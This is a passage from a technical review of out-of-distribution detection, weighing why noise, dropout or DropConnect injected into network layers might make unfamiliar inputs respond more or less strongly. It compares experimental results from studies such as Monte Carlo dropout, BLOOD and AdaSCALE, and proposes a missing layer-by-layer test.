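Even without noise in training, networks can be more stable near their training data. Novak and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on handwritten digits and measured the norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities with respect to the image along closed curves in image space. On a curve through three training digits, the norm dropped sharply near each digit. It stayed uniform on random curves, which didn't pass close to any real image. But the points away from the data were blends of digits or random vectors, which don't represent photographs of an unfamiliar class well.

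This experiment is also confounded because the Jacobian of the probabilities includes the softmax factor. If the slopes of the logits are about the same everywhere, as Novak and colleagues assume in one of their derivations, its norm depends mainly on the probabilities. The dips near the digits could then reflect high confidence, which maximum softmax probability already detects. The dips would show that the network itself is flatter there only if they also appeared in the norm of the logit Jacobian.

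A geometric argument starts from decision boundaries, the surfaces in activation space where the predicted class changes. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, show that penultimate activations with predicted class m lie at least

D_c = (z_m − z_c) / ‖w_m − w_c‖

away from the region where the network predicts class c, and that for the nearest boundary the distance is exact. In any one direction, fixed noise has standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.5, the noise carries an input across a flat boundary 0.5 away in about 16% of runs, and across one 1.5 away in about 0.1%. Liu and Qin find that ID inputs tend to lie farther from the boundaries. On an ImageNet classifier, the average distance alone separated ID from OOD images with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.91 on four OOD datasets.

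*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) repeats the explanation, and *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* cites it to support the idea that unreliable outputs are less robust to noise. At the penultimate layer, though, the argument applies only to label changes, not to logit variance, which is the same for every input. A detector can also compute the distance from one clean forward pass, because the distance depends only on the logits and the fixed weights. The argument does not predict the effect of noise at earlier layers, because the same noise can grow or shrink by different amounts before it reaches the penultimate layer.

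Liu and Qin also point out that distance to the boundaries grows as activations move away from their training average, so an OOD input with unusual activations may lie as far from a boundary as a typical ID input. For an idealized network with spherical, evenly arranged class clusters, they prove that ID inputs lie farther from the boundaries than OOD inputs when both deviate from the average by the same moderate amount. The proof assumes that OOD activations fall outside the dense core of every cluster. In practice, they divide the distance by the deviation, which raised AUROC on texture images from 0.868 to 0.921.

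A third argument comes from research on how language models store concepts. Stefan, in *[Interim research report] Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, starts from the hypothesis that networks represent each feature of a text as a direction in activation space and store far more features than the space has dimensions. The directions must then overlap, so each active feature slightly disturbs many others. To work reliably, the network would need to suppress these small disturbances, and it should suppress weak random noise in the same way. He roughly estimates that 100 of 20,000 features are active for a given text, while random noise spreads thinly over all of them.

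Error correction would make OOD inputs more sensitive to noise only if their activations fall outside the patterns that the network can correct. An unfamiliar text may instead combine familiar features in a new way, and Stefan expects artificial activations built from a few real features to be stable too. His experiments compared real activations with random vectors, not familiar texts with unfamiliar ones, and he warns that the results may have trivial explanations. If the mechanism exists, its effect should be largest for noise added at early layers, because many layers remain to correct it.

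Arora and colleagues suggest one more mechanism, based on the direction of the activations. They define noise sensitivity as a ratio, with noise scaled to the length of the layer's input and the squared change in the output divided by the squared length of the output. For a single matrix M and input x, the ratio is

‖M‖_F²‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²

Let M double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged, so ‖M‖_F² = 5. For x = (1, 0) the ratio is 5/4 = 1.25, and for x = (0, 1) it is 5. The first input lies along the direction that M amplifies most, while the noise spreads over all directions, so the signal grows more than the noise. Without division by the output, fixed noise would give 5σ² for both inputs.

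Training appears to produce this alignment. VGG-19's layers were much more stable to noise after training than with random weights, particularly from the eighth layer onwards. Arora and colleagues also trained another image classifier, AlexNet, on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize them. In the layer they plot, this network was less stable than an AlexNet trained on the true labels.

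Arora and colleagues measured stability on training inputs and leave open whether it holds for all possible inputs. They aimed to explain why networks work on new data from the same source, which requires no comparison with OOD inputs. Their work makes it plausible that OOD inputs are less well aligned with the weights and so more sensitive, but it does not test this. Their ratio also rises when an input produces a small output, even if its Jacobian is ordinary, so a higher ratio on OOD inputs could come from weak activations alone.

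### Reasons to expect a lower response

The opposite view is that a network responds weakly to differences it did not need to distinguish during training. The forum post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* argues that irrelevant differences between inputs produce smaller differences in activations, partly because ReLUs map all negative numbers to zero. This leaves unfamiliar regions of input space "pinched", so a small change to an unfamiliar input should change later activations less. The argument assumes that the differences a network discards are mostly those that distinguish unfamiliar inputs. One commenter objected that the response can also vary widely within the training distribution, so a score that flags weak responses would also flag some in-distribution inputs.

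In the two-unit network, noise changes the output less for input B because one of the units is inactive. If OOD inputs likewise activate fewer of the units after the injection layer, less of the noise reaches the output. Saturated units also weaken the noise. The slope of a sigmoid unit, for example, falls from 0.25 at an input of 0 to 0.007 at an input of 5. The output would therefore be less sensitive to noise for an OOD input that drives such units to extremes, and more sensitive for one that leaves them near the middle because it matches none of the patterns they detect.

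Work on "feature collapse" gives the compression argument some support. According to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), a network can map OOD inputs to regions of activation space that ID inputs occupy. This does not necessarily make the OOD inputs less sensitive, because two inputs can have the same activations even if small changes to one alter those activations much more than small changes to the other. If an OOD input and an ID input have the same activations at some layer, every later layer treats them identically. Noise injected at that layer or later therefore cannot separate them, whatever the score direction, but noise injected earlier might.

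Compression also affects familiar inputs. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse with neural collapse, a tendency of trained classifiers to map all inputs of one class to nearly the same activations. A network that does this must be insensitive to differences within a class, which would make ID inputs respond less than OOD inputs. So the compression argument works only if the network compresses unfamiliar inputs more strongly than members of a known class, and the argument includes no general reason to believe that it does.

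*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. Once the output has settled there, it hardly changes when the input changes, so sensitivity should be low, which is consistent with the pinching argument. This applies most clearly to far-OOD inputs and to noise added to the input. A near-OOD photograph may be too close to the training data for the effect to show.

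For a classifier, whether OOD inputs respond more or less than ID inputs can still depend on whether the response is measured in logits or probabilities. If two classes are equally common in training, the constant prediction is 0.5 for each, where the softmax probabilities are most sensitive to changes in the logits. This sensitivity is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large at 0.5 as at 0.99. An OOD input predicted at 0.5 would therefore vary less in its logits than an ID input predicted at 0.99 but more in its probabilities, unless its logit variation were less than 1/25 of the ID input's.

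The arguments also differ in where the effect should appear.

| Argument | Predicted response of OOD inputs | Injection layers where it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Training compensates for noise | Higher | Layers that received noise in training, if ReLUs follow |
| Nearby decision boundaries | More label changes | Penultimate layer |
| Error correction | Higher | Early layers |
| Poor alignment with the weights | Higher relative to the output | Any layer, with noise scaled to activations |
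| Compression and inactive units | Lower | Layers before the compression occurs |
| Predictions approach a constant | Lower in the logits | The input, mainly for far-OOD data |

More than one of these mechanisms can operate in the same network, and their relative importance may change with depth or with the OOD dataset. The calculation for the penultimate layer can be used to check experiments, because fixed noise injected there should give the logit variance an AUROC of 0.5. If the AUROC differs from 0.5 and the network has no normalization layer between the injection point and the logits, the noise was probably not fixed or the code contains an error.

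### Stable but wrong outputs

The bound of Mi and colleagues may look like a way around these disagreements, because it connects variance to error without describing the network at all. Its proof has two steps. Z is again a noisy prediction, Y the true value and C the error of the average prediction. By the triangle inequality,

|Z − Y| ≤ |Z − E[Z]| + C

An error of at least t therefore requires Z to lie at least t − C from its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most Var(Z)/(t − C)² for any distribution of Z, provided that t is greater than C.

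Only C depends on the true value, and it cannot be determined from the noisy runs. Suppose a network estimates the distances to two objects that are both 2 meters away. For the first, the noisy estimates average 2 meters with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the second, they average 5 meters with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance is 25 times as high for the first object, so a variance score would flag the correct estimate and pass the one that is wrong by 3 meters. The bound holds for both objects, but it is of little help for the second, where it only guarantees that errors above 3.5 meters have a probability of at most 4%.

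Mi and colleagues compared their score, which uses the variance alone, with a version of the bound that also uses the true C. When they injected noise into a network that sharpens images, the score had a correlation of 0.288 with the error at each pixel, and the version with C had a correlation of 0.583. Much of the information about the errors was therefore in the true C, which a real detector does not have.

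A classifier can be confidently wrong on an OOD input and still respond little to noise. If it labels a house number "truck" with a probability of 0.99, and noise in its inner layers barely changes the logits, the variance is low even though none of its labels is correct. The proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that confidence tends to 1 far from the training data contains an extreme case. Once a scaled-up input enters its final linear region, the Jacobian from the input to the logits stays constant while the gap between the top logit and the others keeps growing. The variance of the probabilities under fixed weak input noise therefore tends to zero.

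Confident errors of this kind also occur on ordinary test images. Novak and colleagues compared the network's Jacobian norm at each test image with its loss on that image. The network misclassified most of the images with the highest norms, which supports using high sensitivity as a warning. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, so a threshold on noise sensitivity would have accepted them.

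## Experiments that inject noise or dropout inside vision networks

Most researchers who perturb the inner layers of a vision network and measure the output were trying to predict the network's errors on familiar kinds of image. Only a few have tested OOD inputs, and they used dropout or a close variant, not Gaussian noise.

### Networks trained with dropout

Dropout sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability p, making a new random choice on every forward pass. It normally runs only during training, where it stops a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at test time, runs the network many times on the same input and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. The justification is Bayesian. Each random pattern of dropped units gives a slightly different network, and these networks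 act as samples from an approximate distribution over the weights that fit the training data. Where the training data only weakly constrain the weights, the sampled networks should give different outputs.

Dropout is a form of noise that scales with the activations. An activation of size a gets noise with variance p(1 − p)a², so at p = 0.1 the standard deviation is 30% of the activation, and an inactive unit gets no noise at all. For dropout at the penultimate layer, the total logit variance is

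p(1 − p) Σⱼ hⱼ²‖Wⱼ‖²

where Wⱼ contains the weights from activation j to the logits. This depends on h, so dropout avoids the tie between inputs that fixed Gaussian noise produces at that layer. But it also tends to give inputs with large activations a high score, whether or not they are familiar.

Postels and colleagues replace the repeated runs with a single calculation that carries the variance through the network:

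1. Start with zero variance at the input. At the first dropout layer, give each activation the variance p(1 − p)a².
2. At a linear layer with weight matrix A, turn the covariance matrix Σ into AΣAᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a nonlinearity with Jacobian J, turn Σ into JΣJᵀ. This step is an approximation.
4. At any later dropout layer, combine the incoming variance with that of the new noise.
5. Use the variance that reaches the output as the score.

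Propagating the covariance matrix through the network took 0.06 seconds on small regression datasets, while 10,000 dropout samples took three to five seconds. The matrix is too large for images because a layer with N activations needs N² entries, so Postels and colleagues keep only the variances on its diagonal. Suppose two activations have variances of 0.36 and 0.09, and the next unit multiplies them by 3 and −1 and adds the results. Ignoring covariance, the variance of the sum is 9 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.09 = 3.33.

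The shortcut estimates variance without sampling, but it ignores the correlation between units that receive the same noisy activation. It was tested on Bayesian SegNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, with dropout in its central layers. Its estimates differed from those of sampling by 93.7% of the mean sampled variance, although both methods highlighted similar regions. Only the order of the scores matters for a detector, so errors in their scale don't necessarily make detection worse.

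Two experiments involve unfamiliar data. In the first, a small network learned a noisy sine curve from inputs between 0 and 20, and the standard deviation of its predictions grew outside that range. The second compared a SegNet trained without pedestrians and cyclists, using dropout only before the final classifier layer, with a network trained on all classes. Uncertainty rose proportionally more for the two withheld classes than for any other class.

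The SegNet result doesn't show how well the score would detect a pedestrian. Postels and colleagues give no AUROC, and they note that uncertainty is high mainly at the edges of objects, so a familiar class with many edges could score higher than a withheld one. Because they measured the spread of the softmax probabilities, the rise may reflect lower confidence on the withheld classes, which softmax entropy would measure without any noise.

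In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that whether OOD inputs have a larger or smaller spread than in-distribution inputs can depend on how one measures the spread. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with dropout before every layer, ran it 32 times on each image, and measured the spread as the largest distance between any two of the resulting last-layer vectors. With ordinary Euclidean distance, images of letters (the OOD data) had a smaller spread than digits after ten epochs of training. After 100 epochs, the letters tended to have the larger spread, though the two groups overlapped considerably. With spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, the letters had the smaller spread even after 100 epochs.

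They explain that the Euclidean spread mostly reflected the length of the logit vector, with almost the same relationship for digits and letters. This fits how dropout works, since an input that activates the network weakly also gets weak noise. Cosine distance, which ignores length, reversed the result after ten epochs. Letters had the larger spread, and the groups separated better. Logit variance is a Euclidean measure, so a study that used it with dropout could report low OOD sensitivity just because OOD activations are small.

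Nguyen and colleagues also trained a second classifier to detect OOD images from the entropy, the MSP and one other statistic of the dropout runs, and then added the cosine spread at every layer to its inputs. With a random forest and 1,000 training examples of each kind, this raised AUROC from about 0.96 to between 0.978 and 0.988 on OOD datasets not used in training. The gain suggests that the spread contains information missing from the averaged output. But the detector needs OOD examples for training, and it uses all the layers at once, so the result doesn't show which layer to perturb.

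Dropout has helped less in larger experiments. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) tested ImageNet classifiers on classes missing from their training data, averaging the probabilities from 30 dropout runs and taking the entropy of the average. This detected the new classes better than MSP, but it differed from MSP in using entropy as well as dropout. Compared with the entropy of a single pass without dropout, it was only slightly better at most levels of difficulty, and it made detection worse for a few networks.

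More recent work has applied the same method with other kinds of noise. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) randomly skips parts of an object detector, and this works about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Its test images show familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar styles, such as tattoos (a covariate shift). Faster R-CNN's average entropy nearly doubled on the tattoos, from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETRx's rose only marginally, even though its detection accuracy fell by about 69%. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on the network, and a threshold that suits one network may miss almost all the shifted images in another.

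### Noise in a finished network

Mi and colleagues tested whether the network needs to be trained with the noise. They took already trained networks and applied either Gaussian noise or dropout at one location at a time, using six strengths of each. Two of the networks, SRGAN and SRresnet, sharpen low-resolution images, and each had four possible injection points. The third, FCRN, estimates the distance to every point in a photograph of a room, and had three points for noise and two for dropout. For comparison, they also tried flipping or rotating the input image, running the network and reversing the flip or rotation in the output.

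They then checked whether the variance was high where the network's error was large. The table gives the correlation between average variance and average absolute error across whole images, with eight samples per image unless marked otherwise.

| Perturbation | FCRN (depth) | SRGAN (sharpening) | SRresnet (sharpening) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, test time only | 0.708 | 0.774 | 0.056 |
| Dropout, test time only | 0.677 | 0.884 | 0.401 |
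| Flips and rotations of the input | 0.596 (two samples) | 0.930 | 0.359 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.471 | 0.942 | 0.408 |

Noise was the best of the four for depth and the worst for both sharpening networks. On SRresnet it was almost useless by this measure, although its correlation with squared error was 0.266, the same as for test-time dropout. The sharpening figures are imprecise because they come from Set14, which has only 14 images. A 95% confidence interval around 0.774 runs from roughly 0.41 to 0.92. The ranking on SRGAN seems more reliable because noise also came last for small patches and single pixels.

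The depth result overstates the advantage of noise over Monte Carlo dropout. FCRN came with one dropout layer, just before its last convolution, and its developers had not released the training code, so Mi and colleagues could run Monte Carlo dropout only there. They could inject noise in the middle of the network, however. They expect that a network retrained with dropout in its middle layers would do about as well as test-time dropout. The gap between 0.708 and 0.471 may therefore be due to where the noise and dropout were applied.

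The SRGAN column is a better test of whether training with dropout matters, because the researchers could retrain that network with dropout at any of the four locations. Training with dropout raised the pixel-level correlation slightly, from 0.376 to 0.390 with 32 samples. So a network can respond more strongly where it is wrong even if it never learned to compensate for the perturbation. The experiment did not test whether this holds for OOD inputs, because all the test images were of a familiar kind.

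In all three networks, the perturbations that best predicted error were those that barely increased it. Mi and colleagues call these perturbations tolerable, and their bound on the error gives a theoretical reason to prefer tolerable perturbations. Training with dropout made dropout tolerable at most locations in SRGAN. Without such training, dropout was tolerable mainly in the middle layers. Mi and colleagues suggest that many activations there carry overlapping information, so losing a few does little damage. With Gaussian noise, a small σ was enough.

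This probably explains why location mattered more for dropout, which usually worked best in the middle layers in all three networks. Noise also usually worked best there in FCRN, but the sharpening networks showed no similar pattern, and Mi and colleagues recommend tuning σ instead. They report each method at its best setting, which for noise in the sharpening networks was the best of 24 combinations of location and strength. This favors methods with many settings, but noise still came last in the sharpening networks.

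The effect of dropout's location varies across tasks. Postels and colleagues report that the Bayesian SegNet paper found no effect of location on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) tested dropout at several locations in ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network, under changes in the appearance of the images. For classification, dropout in only the fully connected layer after the feature extractor made the network more robust. For locating objects, dropout in only the last layer improved calibration but in most cases gave less accurate bounding boxes than full Monte Carlo dropout. The best location depended on the task and the type of change, so the middle-layer result may not carry over to OOD detection.

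### Choosing the strength of injected dropout

A tolerable perturbation can be so weak that the variance is far smaller than the error it should predict. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this problem in networks trained without dropout. High rates spoil the predictions, while low rates produce a variance that is much too small. Their remedy is to multiply every variance by one constant, computed on validation data:

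c = average of (squared error / variance)

If two validation examples have squared errors of 4 and 9 and variances of 0.01 and 0.03, the ratios of squared error to variance are 400 and 300. Their mean, c, is 350, so the rescaled variances are 3.5 and 10.5. This value of c makes the observed errors most likely if they follow a Gaussian distribution with the rescaled variance.

Ledda and colleagues tested the method on eight small regression datasets and five image datasets for counting people in crowds. The crowd-counting network's error grew exponentially at the dropout rates they had used before, so they lowered the range to between 0.1% and 1%. Rescaling gave a much better likelihood even at these low rates, but calibration remained poor until they adjusted the scaling constant further. Before that adjustment, the gap between the stated and actual coverage of the confidence intervals averaged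 more than 0.3 in most cases, where the worst possible value is 0.5.

The rescaling has no effect on AUROC, but it shows that a weak perturbation can still be informative when its raw variance looks very small. Ledda and colleagues tested no OOD inputs and list OOD detection as future work. They also used the same dropout rate in every layer.

*Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate dropout rate for each layer and each input. Its algorithm applies dropout to a layer, estimates how much information the layer's activations lose, and lowers the rate if the loss is above a target or raises it if below. It repeats this up to 30 times per layer, then makes 30 noisy runs with the chosen rates. The need for different rates was clearest in a network that outlines organs in medical scans. As the dropout rate rose from 5% to 20%, the later layers, which build the outline,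 lost about 40% of their information, while the earlier layers stayed more stable. Comparing layers at one dropout rate would therefore partly measure how much information each layer loses to the same dropout, a problem that also arises with a fixed σ.

Without dropout, the network correctly classified 68% of a set of microscope images of kidney cells. A constant dropout rate of 10% in every layer reduced this to 31%, while *Rate-In* with a comparable target kept it at 64%. Zeevi and colleagues also blurred or otherwise corrupted the same kinds of medical image for what they call an out-of-distribution analysis. *Rate-In* again kept accuracy higher, at 59% against 34% on the corrupted kidney images. But these images still belong to the known classes, and the test measured the network's accuracy and whether it was uncertain about its mistakes. It did not measure whether uncertainty separates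 corrupted images from clean ones.

Setting the dropout rate separately for each input could hurt a detector. If OOD activations lose information more easily, *Rate-In* will give them a lower rate, which may remove the difference in output variance that the detector relies on. In that case, the chosen rate might be a better OOD score than the variance. Zeevi and colleagues did not test this.

### The missing layer-by-layer test

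Kamath, Gnaneshwar and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Know Where To Drop Your Weights*, come closest to comparing injection layers on OOD data. They used DropConnect, which zeroes individual weights where dropout zeroes whole units, in a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers from SVHN were the OOD inputs. To save computation, they left the first 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers free of noise and ran only the remaining layers 25 times. The score was the entropy of the averaged probabilities. These are the AUROCs for three probabilities of dropping a weight:

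| Layers left free of noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.883 | 0.887 | 0.866 |
| First 4 | 0.890 | 0.877 | 0.868 |
| First 8 | 0.883 | 0.885 | 0.874 |
| First 12 | 0.893 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| First 16 | 0.896 | 0.887 | 0.888 |

Adding noise to only the last few layers worked at least as well as adding it throughout the network. Kamath and colleagues say the differences were less than 1% AUROC, but at a drop probability of 30% the range is 2.2 points. They report one value per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They had expected larger differences, and suggest that DropConnect may not capture this kind of uncertainty well.

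The small gain seems to come mainly from the network becoming more confident on familiar images. At 30%, removing noise from the first 16 layers lowered the average entropy for CIFAR-10 images from 0.219 to 0.138, a much larger relative drop than for the house numbers, which fell from 0.732 to 0.695. This widened the gap between the two sets, and it could happen even if house numbers weren't especially sensitive to noise in late layers. A network with no noise at all might do just as well, but Kamath and colleagues report no such comparison for OOD detection.

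Their experiment also differs from a layer-by-layer noise test in three other ways. Each setting perturbs a whole block of layers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any single layer. The network was trained with the same noise, so its weights and accuracy change from one setting to the next. The experiment also uses the entropy of an averaged prediction, which can be high because the prediction has high entropy on every run, even if it hardly changes between runs.

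A literature search in December 2026 found no study that adds random noise to one layer of a classifier at a time and reports an OOD AUROC for each layer, though one may exist. *APEX* (2026) similarly perturbs hidden activations at test time while keeping the input and weights fixed. When the noise is weak, the response measures "sample regularity", roughly how typical an example is. This is related to familiarity, but an atypical example of a known class is still in-distribution.

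Two recent papers compare layers on OOD data using interventions other than random noise, and one finds that its method works better late in the network while the other favors the start. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) sets the activations with the largest gradients to zero. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 35.21% when it did this in the second block of layers and 23.15% at the penultimate layer. *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection* (2026) feeds fine image detail back into the network as part of training, and works best when the detail is added at the very start. We can't predict from either result where random noise would work best, because the first method removes activations that support a prediction and the second improves what the network learns.

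Other methods perturb only the end of the network. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shifts the penultimate activations in a chosen direction, and *WeiPer* (2024) perturbs the weights of the final linear map. Neither contradicts the result that random noise from a fixed distribution, added to the penultimate activations, gives every input the same logit variance, because neither method adds such noise. For example, random noise of standard deviation σ on the final weights gives each logit a variance of σ²‖h‖², which depends on the input through its penultimate activations h.

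The missing experiment would use an ordinary classifier trained without noise. The experimenter would add Gaussian noise to one hidden layer at a time, choosing σ so that the noise changes the predicted label of the same small share of ID validation images at every layer. They would record the logit variance of each test image and compute AUROC separately for near-OOD and far-OOD data. The score direction should stay the same throughout, so that an AUROC below 0.5 indicates a reversal. Noise at the penultimate layer should give an AUROC of 0.5, so a clearly different value there would suggest a bug in the code.

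Scores from a clean forward pass on the same images would show whether the noise adds anything, and several training runs would show whether differences as small as those of Kamath and colleagues are real. The amount of computation is not much of an obstacle. In a network of 20 layers that each take the same computation, 32 noisy runs from each of the 19 hidden layers take about as much as 305 ordinary passes per image. Repeating the test on a copy of the network trained with noise would show whether that training makes OOD inputs more sensitive, as Postels and colleagues' reasoning implies.

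## Experiments that read the response at internal layers

A detector can also measure the effect of a disturbance at an inner layer by comparing that layer's activations with and without the disturbance. A layer that works well for measuring the effect may not work well for injecting the disturbance.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly each layer of a text classifier responds to small changes in the layer before it. Javid and colleagues changed the input image of a diffusion model and read one of its inner layers. Regmi changed a few pixels and read the penultimate layer of an image classifier. All three found larger responses for OOD inputs. The forum post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* describes a similar test on photographs, but that test classifies an image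 as OOD when the response is small.

| Method | Change enters | Read-out point | Response measured | Large response suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelenić and colleagues | a hidden layer | the next layer | squared norm of the Jacobian | OOD |
| Javid and colleagues | input image, in 32 random directions | one layer in the second half of the network | three largest eigenvalues of the response | OOD |
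| Regmi | 5% of the image's color values | penultimate layer | shift of the largest 1% of activations | OOD |
| *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* | input image | third-last convolutional state | fall in cosine similarity | ID |

### From one layer to the next

Jelenić and colleagues expect training to produce smooth transitions between layers for familiar texts, as each layer turns them into slightly more abstract features. Unfamiliar texts do not fit that progression, so their transitions should be rougher. For the map from layer l to layer l + 1, with Jacobian J, the score is

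φₗ(x) = ‖J‖_F²

and a high value suggests OOD. If weak noise of standard deviation σ entered at layer l, the total variance at layer l + 1 would be about σ²φₗ(x). The method, called BLOOD, therefore measures the same kind of sensitivity as a noise test, but it follows the disturbance through one layer instead of all the way to the output.

Computing the whole Jacobian takes one forward evaluation per activation, which is slow for wide layers. Jelenić and colleagues estimate its norm with random vectors instead:

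1. Draw a vector v with one standard normal number per activation in layer l, and a vector w with one per activation in layer l + 1.
2. Use automatic differentiation to compute Jv, the rate at which layer l + 1 changes when layer l moves along v.
3. Multiply Jv by w to get the single number wᵀJv, and square it.
4. Repeat with 50 pairs of vectors and average the squares.

The average is correct because wᵀJv is the sum of wᵢJᵢⱼvⱼ over all i and j. The random numbers are independent with mean 0, so when this sum is squared, every product of two different terms averages to zero, while the square of each term averages to Jᵢⱼ². Suppose J doubles the first of two activations and leaves the second unchanged, so φ = 4 + 1 = 5. If each random number is 1 or −1 with equal probability, wᵀJv is ±2 ± 1. Its square is 9 half the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 5.

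With Gaussian vectors, the relative standard error of the estimate is between √(2/M) and √(8/M) for M pairs, depending on how many directions J responds in. For 50 pairs this is 20% to 40%, so sampling error may account for some of the overlap between ID and OOD scores. Averaging ‖Jv‖² without the vector w would reduce the error to 20% or less with no extra computation, since step 2 already computes all of Jv.

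Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, to classify texts from eight datasets. The OOD texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied corpus. They computed φ for the activations of the marker token that represents the whole text. One version of the score averages φ over all the maps between layers, and the other uses only the last map. The table gives the AUROCs of both versions, averaged over five training runs.

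| ID texts | RoBERTa, all maps | RoBERTa, last map | ELECTRA, all maps | ELECTRA, last map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.506 | 0.728 | 0.744 | 0.781 |
| Subjectivity | 0.520 | 0.747 | 0.741 | 0.774 |
| News topics (AG-News) | 0.775 | 0.620 | 0.657 | 0.803 |
| Question types (TREC) | 0.696 | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| Patents | 0.872 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.967 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.914 | 0.932 | 0.846 | 0.917 |
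| Movie genres | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.805 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroups | 0.835 | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.825 |

The last map did better than the average over all maps on all eight datasets with ELECTRA but on only five with RoBERTa, where the average led by more than 15 points on AG-News. The average adds up raw squared norms, so one layer with a large Jacobian can outweigh the others even if it responds equally to ID and OOD texts. The same problem arises when comparing layers at one fixed σ, and it might explain why the average was close to chance on two datasets with RoBERTa.

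Jelenić and colleagues define the last map as ending at the logits. If that map were linear, its Jacobian would be the same for every text and its AUROC would be 0.5, as in the calculation for noise at the penultimate layer. The AUROCs in the table are well above 0.5, so the last map in these models must contain a nonlinearity. The result does not apply to image classifiers in which only a linear map follows the penultimate layer.

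Jelenić and colleagues attribute the difference in smoothness between ID and OOD texts to training. On Amazon reviews, they compared the models before and after training on the classification task. Training changed the activations of the upper layers most, and the difference in smoothness was largest where the activations had changed most. This supports the idea that networks become more stable near their training data. The softmax that produces the class probabilities could have caused the apparent stability in Novak and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, but not here, because BLOOD stops before it.

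The simplest explanation is that training smooths only the regions of activation space that ID texts occupy, which looks plausible for ELECTRA. Training changed the last-layer activations of a randomly chosen ID text more than those of a randomly chosen OOD text in 76% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. For RoBERTa on the last four datasets in the table, the figure was only 34% to 50%, yet BLOOD still worked. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that these harder tasks require larger changes to the network, which make it rougher for OOD texts as a side effect.

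To test this, they reduced three of the harder datasets to two classes each. With RoBERTa, training now changed ID texts more than OOD texts, and the AUROC of the last map fell from 0.895 to 0.797 on patents, from 0.932 to 0.882 on reviews and from 0.852 to 0.848 on movie genres. With ELECTRA, it fell from 0.967 to 0.717 on patents but rose slightly on movie genres, from 0.906 to 0.914. Task difficulty therefore seems to matter, but its effect varies widely between models and datasets.

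BLOOD was much weaker on OOD texts that resembled the training data. When half of the newsgroups served as ID and the other half as OOD, the last map reached 0.616 with RoBERTa and 0.625 with ELECTRA. With film reviews as ID and Yelp reviews as OOD, it reached 0.627 with RoBERTa and 0.594 with ELECTRA. The Yelp test is a covariate shift because the labels are still positive and negative. A detector of new classes should therefore not flag these reviews, and BLOOD's response to them suggests that it partly measures differences in style or subject.

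### Small changes to an image

Regmi changes the image once. The method computes how strongly each color value affects the logit of the predicted class and selects the 5% with the least effect. It moves each of these by 0.5 in the direction that raises the logit, then runs the network again. The score Q is the total absolute shift in the activations that were largest before the change. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 2,048 activations in its penultimate layer, the largest 1% are about 20 activations.

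Moving 5% of the values by 0.5 produces a root-mean-square change of 0.11 per color value over the whole image, compared with 0.002 for the steps of length 0.1 that Javid and colleagues take in images of 32 × 32 pixels. The two methods may scale their pixel values differently, but the gap is large enough that the disturbance is not very weak. Q therefore does not necessarily follow the Jacobian, because some units may switch on or off along the way.

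Used alone on ImageNet with ResNet-50, Q separated near-OOD images from ID images with an AUROC of 0.723 and far-OOD images with 0.681, although far-OOD images are normally easier to detect. Regmi found a similar pattern in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to mislead a network) by dividing the shift on OOD images by the shift on ID images. The ratio was 1.78 for SSB-hard and 1.69 for ImageNet-O, both near-OOD, but only 1.14 for iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of plant photographs. This pattern would fit the argument that networks respond less as inputs move far from the training data, although the ratio still exceeded 1 for all seven OOD datasets.

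Q varies too much between images to make a good detector by itself, so Regmi uses it to adjust another score. The full detector, AdaSCALE, scales up each image's activations or logits before computing the energy, but scales them less when Q is high. It also adds a correction based on the size of the largest activations after the change. These activations are larger on average for ID images, so larger activations cannot explain why OOD images shift more.

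The choice of pixels turned out to matter only in one respect. The table gives the full detector's AUROC for different choices.

| Color values changed | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% with the least effect on the predicted class | 0.790 | 0.961 |
| A random 5% | 0.787 | 0.961 |
| The 5% with the most effect | 0.758 | 0.954 |
| All of them | 0.731 | 0.950 |

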